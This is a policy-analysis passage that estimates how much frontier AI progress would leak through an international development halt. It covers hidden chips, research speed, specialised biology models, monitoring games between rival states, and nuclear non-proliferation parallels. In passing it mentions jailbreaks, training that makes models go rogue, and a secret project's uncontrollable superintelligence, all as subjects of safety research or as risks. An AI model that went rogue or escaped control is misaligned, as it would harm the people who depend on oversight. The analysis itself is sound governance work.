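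Specialised systems could also produce data for training general models. Mathematics is the most likely source, because a computer can check every formal proof and discard the wrong ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next year a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five, and Google said the model's training had drawn on theorem-proving data. Google did not say whether AlphaProof had produced any of that data, so this case only suggests that specialised systems helped train a general one.

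Data from other fields probably helps less. Millions of protein designs would make a general model better at biology, but there is little reason to expect them to improve its planning or programming. Even maths and code modules barely improved general reasoning in the experiments by Morrison and colleagues.

Narrow systems built on general language models are the hardest to contain. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from DeepSeek-V3, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and OpenVLA started from Meta's Llama 2. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, which NTI describes as OpenAI's first frontier model for a single domain, biology and drug discovery. It beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of eleven laboratory-research tasks. A developer who wanted better general reasoning could do much the same training and describe it as work on drug discovery.

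The MIRI draft's limit on post-training would restrain this, because it applies regardless of purpose. An exemption for medical work could remove that protection, so regulators would have good reason to refuse one for anything that starts from a general language model. They might not lose much by refusing, because specialised models still tend to do better at specific biological tasks. NTI cites a November 2025 comparison in which they predicted gene activity better than broad DNA models, although further training might close that gap.

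A general model can also become more useful when the tools around it improve. GPT-Rosalind connects to more than 50 scientific tools and databases, and NTI reports that coding agents have made specialised biology software much easier to use. During a halt, a model with frozen weights could use better protein-design tools every year. It would then do more in biology than any system could before the halt, but the effective-compute measure of leakage would not include this gain.

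### Dangers that narrow models pose by themselves

A narrow model can be dangerous without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that chatbots might help novices carry out attacks that experts already understand, while biological design tools might let experts make something deadlier than anything that exists. GovAI warns that rules written for chatbots, such as reporting requirements for very large training runs, may do little about the design tools.

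Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 1.4% of the biology models that are not frontier language models. Evo 2 is one of the exceptions. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and the finished model could not predict how mutations affect human viruses. But they published the weights, and they warn that further training for a specific task may undo the protection.

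Physical work remains an obstacle to misuse. NTI describes a randomised trial in which language models, as of mid-2025, gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory tasks. That result is less reassuring about trained scientists or state programmes, which already have the skills. Automation may also weaken the obstacle. GPT-5 has designed and run 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, and NTI expects systems within two to five years that design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle.

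A halt on general-purpose AI would leave most of this risk in place, and could increase it if researchers and investors moved into biology. This is a reason for separate controls on dangerous biological work, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. An American bill introduced in February 2026 would make these checks compulsory. Analysts doubt that the bill is enough, because it relies on comparing orders with known sequences, and AI can design working sequences that don't resemble any of them.

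### Where to draw the line

A compute limit is the easiest to check, but it separates specialised models from general ones poorly. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid Evo 2 but permit a general chatbot trained with a third as much compute. Defence models would raise the same problem, in addition to the question of any military exemption. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and uses it because developers can estimate it easily. A limit meant to stop dangerous biology models would have to be much lower. The revoked American threshold for biology models would have covered Evo 2, ESM3 and xTrimo, but most biology models use far less compute, and a small model trained on well-chosen data could still be dangerous.

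A rule based on training data would correctly separate many specialised models from general-purpose ones. Governments could allow larger runs for models that learn only from DNA, weather records or protein structures, and refuse them for models that learn from large amounts of text. Inspectors could check this under the MIRI draft, which gives them access to the data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. The rule would be hard to apply to robots that follow spoken instructions and to image generators, which need captions. It would also be easy to weaken, because wording like "mainly" in the American order leads to arguments about proportions. And it would miss a new kind of general model that learned from a source such as video, with hardly any text.

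The MIRI draft comes closest to separating specialised models from general-purpose ones by their purpose, which works well enough for self-driving cars and medical imaging. But a developer's stated purpose is weak evidence of what the finished model can do. Officials would have to judge each application under pressure from companies that wanted their models classed as specialised. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body makes that decision and the United States and China can each veto it, so a disagreement over one company's "medical" model could become a dispute between governments.

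Capability tests address the real concern most directly, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate on that basis if anyone could predict a model's abilities before training. But inspectors can test a model only after some training, and by then its weights may be easy to copy. They could pause a run at intervals and stop it if general abilities appeared, which the MIRI draft allows for the runs it monitors. However, the Commission considers it infeasible to list every task that a general-purpose model should be able to perform, and a model that fails a test today may pass after a little more training.

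## How much progress would continue in total

Leakage compares growth during a halt with growth without one, so each channel has to become a growth rate before anyone can combine them. Without a halt, yearly progress is the logarithm of the growth in training compute plus the logarithm of the growth in efficiency. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. A halt that froze compute and left research alone would have a leakage of:

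$$L = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 5 + \ln 3} = \frac{1.10}{2.71} \approx 41\%$$

If research also slowed to a third of its normal speed, leakage would fall to 14%. At a tenth of normal speed it would be 4%.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so the table keeps that rate fixed. It varies the other inputs because newer estimates of the efficiency gain are mostly higher than threefold.

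| Normal yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Leakage, research at full speed | Research at a third | Research at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 3× | Historical rate | 41% | 14% | 4% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 53% | 18% | 5% |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 59% | 20% | 6% |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 71% | 24% | 7% |

Training compute may also stop growing fivefold a year even without a halt. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs cannot outgrow the chip supply for long. If training compute grew at that slower rate, freezing it would prevent less progress. With research at full speed, leakage would be 55% if efficiency improved threefold a year and 72% if it improved tenfold.

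Benchmark scores provide a rough but inconclusive check on these shares. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. Fivefold growth in compute a year would then explain about 10 of the 14 points, and better methods would explain only about a quarter of the progress. However, Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If the largest runs barely grew in that time, methods account for nearly all of that year's gain.

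### Research needs chips too

These calculations assume that a government could freeze compute without slowing research. But researchers test their ideas on chips, and a halt might also freeze or shrink the supply of chips for those tests.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute is the only thing that limits research. Efficiency A improves according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

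$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda}$$

X is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that of X. If compute grows half as fast, efficiency eventually does too, and overall progress is half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They measured progress by the length, in human working time, of the software tasks a model can complete. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and the slowdown would delay an 80% success rate by seven years.

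A halt would be a much sharper slowdown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes λ/β roughly 1. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, λ and β are both about one half. Freezing X at its current level then gives:

$$\frac{A_T}{A_0} = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \times T\right)^2$$

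After ten years, efficiency would have improved about 42-fold instead of 59,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a third of normal progress, so leakage over the decade would be 14% even if nobody banned any research. Leakage over five years would be higher, at 20%, because the slowdown builds up gradually.

Leakage depends on what the halt covers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. A ban on large runs alone would leave most of the other 90% in place and free to grow, so research might continue at close to full speed and leakage might approach 41%. If the halt also capped chip production and monitored experiments, leakage would be closer to 14%.

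Leakage could be even lower if new methods help only in larger runs. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers, without endorsing it, an extreme version in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Capabilities would then stop improving some time after compute stopped growing.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett's study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, suggests that research may need fewer chips than Whitfill and colleagues assume. Better data may explain much of the recent gain in efficiency, and cleaning or writing data depends more on money and labour than on chips. Whitfill and colleagues' model also leaves out the possibility of AI systems doing enough research to speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

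### Catching up before moving ahead

So far the calculation has assumed that somebody can still train a model as large as the frozen frontier. A secret project would usually start with smaller runs, and nothing it did would count as leakage until it had caught up. Suppose its best run has one-twentieth of the frozen frontier's effective compute, and its efficiency doubles each year. It would catch up after:

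$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 2} \approx 4.3 \text{ years}$$

This project would therefore cause no leakage in a four-year halt and about 4% in a five-year halt. In a ten-year halt it would cause about 17%, because the project would spend more than half of the decade ahead of the old frontier.

The project could close the gap sooner by copying. MIRI expects a 20-fold yearly gain for catching up, and at that rate the project would need one year. The pace would not last once the project reached the frozen frontier.

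For any actor, let G be the gap to the frozen frontier in effective compute, r the normal yearly gain in efficiency, and s the speed of research as a fraction of normal. If the actor's compute stays constant, leakage over T years is:

$$L = \frac{s \ln r \times T - \ln G}{(\ln 5 + \ln r) \times T}$$

A negative result means that the actor never catches up, and leakage is zero.

### Three illustrative cases

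The three cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. They apply the formula to a ten-year halt that begins at the end of 2026, when the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents.

The numbers of hidden chips come from the AI Futures Project's low, median and high estimates of what China could secretly obtain, which are 0.1%, 0.75% and 1.4% of the world's stock. In the tight and middling cases, a research ban leaves a tenth of the research effort, the top of Scher's range. Progress falls in proportion to effort in the tight case and by the square-root rule in the middling case. The loose case has no research ban.

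Each hidden project uses half of its chips for a year-long run and the rest for experiments. It loses half of the run's compute because it must train across many small sites. None of its chips fail, and it adds no new ones. It starts with methods as good as the frontier's.

| | Tight enforcement | Middling enforcement | Loose enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 375,000 | 700,000 |
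| Research speed, relative to normal | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| Countries outside | None with many chips | Small ones with 1% of the world's chips and no frontier laboratory | China, with 10% of the world's chips |
| Largest run, compared with the frozen frontier | 4% | 30% | At least equal |
| Time to catch up, if efficiency normally triples | 29 years | 3.3 years | Almost none |
| Leakage, if efficiency normally triples | 0% | 9% | 41% |
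| Leakage, if efficiency normally rises tenfold | 0% | 17% | 59% |

In the tight case, the hidden project's best model after ten years would have about an eighth of the frozen frontier's effective compute. Even if the project trained in one place and avoided the loss from scattered sites, it would need 23 years to catch up.

In the middle case, the project would pass the old frontier in the fourth year and end the decade with about 12 times the old frontier's effective compute. Normal progress would achieve that gain in about 11 months, so the halt would have delayed progress by roughly nine years.

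China sets the pace of progress in the loose case. A year-long run on a fifth of its 5 million chips would use about three times the compute of the frozen frontier, enough to cancel most of a seven-month lag, so the table assumes China starts level with the frontier. The 41% leakage figure also assumes that researchers everywhere keep publishing at their old speed. If China had to rely on its own research, that research would run at about a third of normal speed under the square-root rule, and leakage would be about 14% if China's compute stayed constant. If China instead kept adding chips, so that the compute of its largest runs doubled every two years, and research stayed at full speed, leakage would be 53%.

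The hidden chips hardly matter if China stays outside the halt, but they would matter a great deal if it joined. With research at full speed, the hidden project in the loose case would produce 38% leakage on its own. A halt that included every major country but did not restrict research would therefore leak almost as much as one that China refused to join.

### Why the channels do not add up

Several channels use the same chips and people. Chips smuggled into China count as hidden chips if China joins the halt and as part of an outsider's open stock if it doesn't. A defence contractor's exempt data centre may be one it used for commercial work the year before. A researcher who moves to Abu Dhabi is no longer available to a secret project in Shanghai. The effect of research on specialised models is already part of the general research speed, so adding it separately would count it twice.

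Only the best model in the world counts as leakage, so different actors' leakage shouldn't be added together, even if they share nothing. Suppose that, in the middling case, a small country outside the halt hired experienced developers and openly ran 500,000 chips. It would produce about 13% leakage and the hidden project 9%, but the world's leakage would be 13%, not 22%. If the two pooled their chips, it would rise to only about 14%, because extra chips increase the size of runs only once, while better methods improve every later run.

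Other channels reinforce each other, so adding up their separate effects would give too low a figure. In the tight case, where leakage is zero, raising the hidden chips to 700,000 adds 2 points and raising research to full speed adds 29, but doing both adds 38. This is because a new method is of little use to someone without chips, and a hidden data centre adds little once research has nearly stopped.

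Barnett maps how 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI affect one another. In this map, failing to track existing chips worsens the effects of distributed training and algorithmic progress, because both can then be used on more unmonitored hardware. Failed research restrictions can cause algorithmic progress, better distributed training and new approaches to AI. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and untracked chips as difficult to recover, so failed research restrictions would do more lasting damage than failed chip tracking.

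One government could also combine several channels. It might sign the agreement, hide some chips, claim an exemption for others, and train on both using methods published by foreign researchers. The correct way to estimate its progress is to add up its compute and apply the formula once to the total.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middling case, with efficiency normally tripling each year and leakage of 9%, and changes one assumption at a time.

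| Assumption | Range | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of research during the halt | 10% to 100% of normal | 0% to 36% |
| Normal yearly gain in efficiency | 2× to 50× | 5% to 21% |
| Hidden H100-equivalents | 50,000 to 700,000 | 2% to 11% |
| Length of the halt | 5 to 20 years | 5% to 11% |
| Hidden chips that fail each year | 20% to none | 1% to 9% |
| Normal yearly growth in training compute | 5× to 2.5× | 9% to 12% |

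Research speed affects the result by far the most, but it is also the input with the least evidence, because it rests on Scher's informal guess and the square-root rule. A 14-fold increase in hidden chips changes the result less than a threefold increase in research speed, because the number of chips enters the formula once, through the gap G, while research compounds every year.

Chip failure has a large effect for the same reason. If a fifth of the hidden chips broke each year, the project's runs would shrink almost as fast as its methods improved, and leakage would nearly disappear. Diverting small numbers of new chips from legal factories would increase leakage.

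The choice of baseline can change every figure. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If progress without a halt would have continued at that faster rate, the same hidden progress would be half as large a share of it, and the middling case would leak under 5%. But much of the acceleration came from AI help with research, and a hidden project would also have the frozen models. If they doubled the project's research speed too, its leakage would be back above 9%, because it would also catch up sooner.

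### How published estimates compare

Most published models cover only one channel or input. The best known is Plan A's estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. By the square-root rule, its leakage would be about 7%.

That is close to the middling case, but the two calculations have differences that partly cancel out. Plan A's project has 0.25% of the world's chips and progresses slowly because its own experiments are so small. The project in the middling case has three times that share and benefits from whatever research continues elsewhere. But its leakage starts only after it catches up with the frozen frontier, and the 7% figure doesn't include that delay.

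The baselines are also very different. Plan A's halt begins when AI is about to automate much of its own development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models paced development using the AI Futures Project's estimates. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly every mental task, and by the end the same compute would produce research ten times as fast. Progress at 7% of that pace would be much faster than at 7% of the current trend. If a year at full speed held three ordinary years of progress, 7% of it would equal about 21% of an ordinary year's progress.

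Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Most of the progress in between is legal and deliberate, so the ten-year delay does not measure how much progress would continue despite a ban.

Rahman's simulation of distributed training for MIRI assumes growth rates for software, chips and spending during a halt that together imply 18% of normal growth in effective compute. That figure applies to someone who could already train at the frontier's scale. A smaller project would first have to catch up, which would lower the figure to about 14% over ten years with 375,000 chips. The estimate is higher than the middling case mainly because Rahman assumes slightly faster research and continued hardware improvement.

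Scher's guess about research effort implies less leakage. If effort fell to between 1% and 10% of its old level and progress fell in proportion, leakage would be at most 4%. Under the square-root rule, it would be between 4% and 13%. Extending Whitfill and colleagues' model to a complete freeze on compute would give the lowest long-run estimate, because research would slow every year and leakage would fall towards zero. Their model doesn't account for AI doing research, so it would be least reliable for a halt that began after AI could do so.

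Estimates for a halt by one country are harder to compare, because most of them measure how quickly a rival would catch up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That implies the rival would progress at between a third and two-thirds of normal speed, even with the leader to copy. MIRI estimates that China would catch up in six months, half that time. The square-root rule gives China about a third of normal speed, the bottom of the range implied by the AI Futures Project's numbers, which makes sense if copying accounts for part of the rival's speed while it is catching up.

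## Whether a leaky halt still buys useful time

A leaky halt is worth having if it delays dangerous AI long enough for people to do something useful. The length of the delay depends on leakage and on how far the frozen frontier is from the dangerous level. Suppose superintelligence is one year of normal progress away when the halt begins. In the middling case, the hidden project spends 3.3 years catching up and then advances at about 13.5% of normal speed, so it would get there after about 11 years, a delay of about a decade. In the loose case, where somebody keeps progressing at 41% of normal speed, it would take less than two and a half years, a delay of about 17 months.

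### The case for delay

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith writes that before building each new generation of AI, developers need time to make sure it won't destroy humanity, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference.

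Governments need time too. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, considers time scarcer than chips, energy or capital in the effort to keep AI under control. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a slowdown would let voters and legislators decide how to share the benefits of AI, and let governments prepare for new weapons. It would also give the United States and China time to develop better ways to check on each other, so a halt that leaked badly in its first year might leak less by its fifth.

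Delay postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. By Carlsmith's rough estimate, even if safe superintelligence ended both the deaths and the risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for years, though maybe not for decades.

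Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is less willing to wait, because the paper counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills them is below about 97% (a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years). If waiting lets safety research lower the risk, the best delay is usually a few years. Carlsmith replies that ignoring future generations is a glaring moral omission, and that counting them strengthens the case for waiting.

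A leaky halt gains less time for safety research, but it also delays the benefits of superintelligence by less, so leakage changes the balance between the two less than one might expect. It has a larger effect on who builds superintelligence first, since a secret project might ignore everything that safety researchers had learned.

### Safety research on frozen models

In Bostrom's calculations, very slow safety progress favours building superintelligence sooner, because waiting achieves little. This weakens the case for a halt if researchers need stronger models to make progress on safety.

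Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". AI Frontiers lists problems that researchers could work on now, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and training methods that encourage models to go rogue. Researchers can do both kinds of work with frozen models.

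Researchers could not learn from frozen models alone whether a safeguard would still work on a more capable model. A halt could allow a few larger runs to test this, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body approve runs for safety evaluations. Carlsmith would also allow research on real AI systems, including research by AI, partly because a total ban would be hard to sustain for decades. The objection to allowing safety research is that it can produce discoveries that make AI more capable.

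Lifland and colleagues argue that extra time is most valuable late in AI development, when the risk is greater and smarter AI systems can help with safety and governance. Bostrom recommends moving fast towards human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this reasoning, a halt in 2026 would provide extra time at a less useful stage.

However, a leaky halt is safer at that early stage. If superintelligence were three years of normal progress away instead of one, the hidden project in the middling case would need about 25 years to reach it. Whether an earlier or later halt is better therefore depends on how productive safety research on frozen models turns out to be.

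Some supporters of a long halt would use it to make people more intelligent, so that they could handle superintelligence better. When a commenter proposed this on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a large improvement across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years. If superintelligence were one year away when the halt began, the hidden project would reach it in about ten years. Leakage therefore limits what the halt could realistically be used for. Ten years might be enough to develop better safety tests and inspections, but hardly enough to produce a new generation of scientists.

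### When careful developers stop and others continue

The most common objection is that a halt would restrain the wrong people, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full stop. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to Amodei's milder plan to slow down.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the dangers of a Chinese lead are "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. This is a fair reply to warnings about a lead of a few months, but it would be weaker if a country could use its lead to automate its own research and pull further ahead.

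The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulated what happens when a careful leader slows down and a rival does not. Gan assumes that the rival learns about safety at half the leader's pace. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%, with 67 points coming from the leader's AI and 13 from the rival's. If the leader puts a quarter of its compute into safety and does just enough capability research to stay ahead, the total falls only to 67%, with 64 points coming from the rival's AI. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the total to 97%, because it delays the leader near the end and lets the rival catch up when AI is very capable.

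Other kinds of restraint do much better in the same simulation. A 12-month pause in which the leader moves its research chips to safety work cuts the total to 29%. This assumes that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other side. If both countries run their programmes to completion, the total is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the rival adds half of the leader's safety progress to its own. That is a good reason to publish safety research during a halt, even if a secret project can read it.

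Secrecy adds a danger because a secret project hears only from people with a stake in its success, without the outside evaluators who could warn a more open company that its safeguards are failing. Carlsmith also worries that effective international restraint could concentrate power in whoever enforces it. AI Frontiers responds that inspectors could work inside both countries' laboratories, and that a government that refused them would struggle to hide its projects from theft or sabotage. This argument applies better to large laboratories than to small hidden ones.

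Governments may also have less reason to cheat than the objection implies. Carlsmith imagines that building superintelligence first carries a 50% chance of extinction, that letting a rival do so carries 60%, and that the risk falls to 10% if neither rushes. A government should then rush if its rival is rushing, but wait if its rival is waiting, as long as it values the shared outcome more than about 56% as much as a world it leads alone (0.5 / 0.9). Under those conditions, cooperation is stable without punishment, provided each side believes the other is cooperating. A visible leak could destroy that belief even if it produced little progress.

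### Gan's model of a shrinking warning time

Gan also asked how long two rivals could keep a mutual pause going. The model gives a leader and a follower, and measures capability from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In a simple version, the follower's capability F_B grows in two ways while the leader's, F, is ahead:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta (F - F_B)$$

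The first term, a, is the follower's own research. The second is diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after:

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Gan estimates u from two AI Futures Project figures, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Catching up takes twice as long as the lead because there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a simple model, these figures imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. The full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81%. Nobody has measured this share. With the same catch-up time, the simple model gives 94% for a four-month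 lead and 58% for an eight-month one.

Now suppose that both countries pause for 36 months and the follower secretly restarts. The gap has not changed, but Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, so the later the follower restarts, the faster it closes the gap and the less time the leader has to respond.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time. Inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m findings a month, so they catch a cheat within a warning time of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A caught cheat ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

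$$m \geq \frac{1}{w} \ln\frac{3.2 - 1.0}{2.5 - 1.0} = \frac{0.383}{w}$$

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. Together these conditions require a warning time of at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
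|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth, and both countries would rather race.

The countries could extend the agreement to month 25.5 by also verifying that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, which makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, close to the end of the planned pause. If the cost doubles, the agreement is never worth signing. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

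Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and the payoffs and monitoring cost are not based on evidence. The chip stock also grows faster in the model than in reality, where it recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months. A more evenly matched rival would shorten the agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the standard monitoring cost.

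The result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the simulations give 80%. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and nothing deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

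At the lowest detection rate that would deter cheating in theory, inspectors would catch only 32% of secret restarts in time, so a government that cheated anyway would usually pass the old frontier. But it might gain little by cheating. In Gan's simulation, even a leader that waits the full 36 months overtakes the follower after restarting and finishes first, in month 39.6.

### The jump at the end

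Leakage includes only the progress made during a halt. When the halt ends, developers could also use everything that had built up in the meantime, including unused chips and new methods. This backlog is called an overhang. Lifland and colleagues call the idle compute "dry tinder" and warn that AI could advance extremely fast if an agreement collapsed.

In 2023, Sam Altman made a related argument for moving quickly, saying that if developers always use most of the available hardware, AI improves gradually and society has time to adapt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect sudden effects anyway, because an AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might soon invent methods that let thousands of copies run on the same chips. They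 add that Altman went on to build far more hardware, which creates the surplus that moving quickly was supposed to prevent.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that progress compounds, so speeding it up early could bring dangerous AI significantly sooner. These replies are persuasive against racing, but they give less reason to think a halt would end smoothly.

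The size of the jump depends mostly on whether factories keep making chips. Suppose that in a normal year chips let training compute grow 2.5-fold and efficiency triples, and that a halt lasts five years. The table shows how far behind its normal schedule AI would be after developers used up the backlog, assuming they can do this quickly, no chips fail, and factories resume their old growth rate.

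| Research speed during the halt | Lasting delay if chip production continues | Lasting delay if chip stocks are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 2.3 years |
| A third of normal | 1.8 years | 4.1 years |
| A tenth of normal | 2.5 years | 4.7 years |

With research at a third of its normal speed, the largest possible run after the halt would have about 610 times the old effective compute if chip production had continued, and about six times if it had stopped. Even the 610-fold jump would come after five years of safety research. But society would then face more than three years of normal progress at once, with little chance to test anything along the way, although developers might need many months to get new methods working at the larger scale.

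Freezing the chip stock would also keep Gan's warning time at 12 months or more, because a follower that restarted in the 24th month would have no more chips than one that restarted at the beginning. Inspectors would have no new chips to track, so a secret project could not replenish its supply through small losses from legal factories.

Under the freeze, hospitals, businesses and safety researchers would have to share a fixed amount of computing power, and chipmakers would lose most of their sales. Legal developers would also lose the reserve of extra chips that builds up during a pause, which is what lets Gan's leader overtake a cheat after restarting.

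Plan A makes the opposite choice, allowing more chips while trying to hold back algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that, with abundant chips and few new methods, one easily missed algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect than if chips were scarce. Lifland and colleagues would deal with idle chips through "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, in which countries deliberately build data centres that others could attack if cooperation broke down. That might discourage a government from abandoning the deal, but it would be a frightening way to run an industry that economies depend on.

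### What non-proliferation achieved

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a dangerous technology that an imperfect agreement helped to contain. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb, six countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and, very probably, Israel. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them in the 56 years since, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The rate fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every 14. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s.

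North Korea is the only country to have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built a nuclear weapon, and it announced its withdrawal before doing so. The discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme led the IAEA to strengthen inspections with a 1997 protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

It is fairer to credit the limited number of nuclear states to the wider system of alliances, inspections, export controls and pressure than to the treaty alone. American protection made a bomb less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan, and American pressure helped to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Many governments never wanted the weapons or could not afford them, and some of those that wanted them most already had them by 1970. Nobody can say exactly how many more nuclear states there would have been without that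 system.

People probably underestimate how often governments and others hold back a technology, because technologies that nobody deployed leave little evidence. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* describes varied cases in which they delayed or gave up technologies that had once seemed inevitable. It also says that this record does not show that restraint on advanced AI would be easy or wise.

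*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear nonproliferation system, under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could still train frontier models in a joint project, much as the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons. A halt would ask the leading countries to stop as well, which they might find harder to accept, though it would seem fairer to everyone else.

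The parallel is weakest on technology. Modern centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that older plants needed to enrich uranium, but that improvement took decades. At the historical rate, AI training would become 50 times as efficient in about three and a half years. Export controls on a fixed list of equipment would therefore lose effectiveness much sooner for AI, unless the halt also slowed research.

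A single failure could also be harder to recover from with AI than with nuclear weapons. Each new nuclear state made the world more dangerous, but the treaty survived, and its members could learn from the breach and tighten the rules. If one secret project built a superintelligence it could not control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. The nuclear comparison is more encouraging for harms that grow with the number of people who have a technology, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. For those, slowing the spread by two-thirds would be a substantial success.
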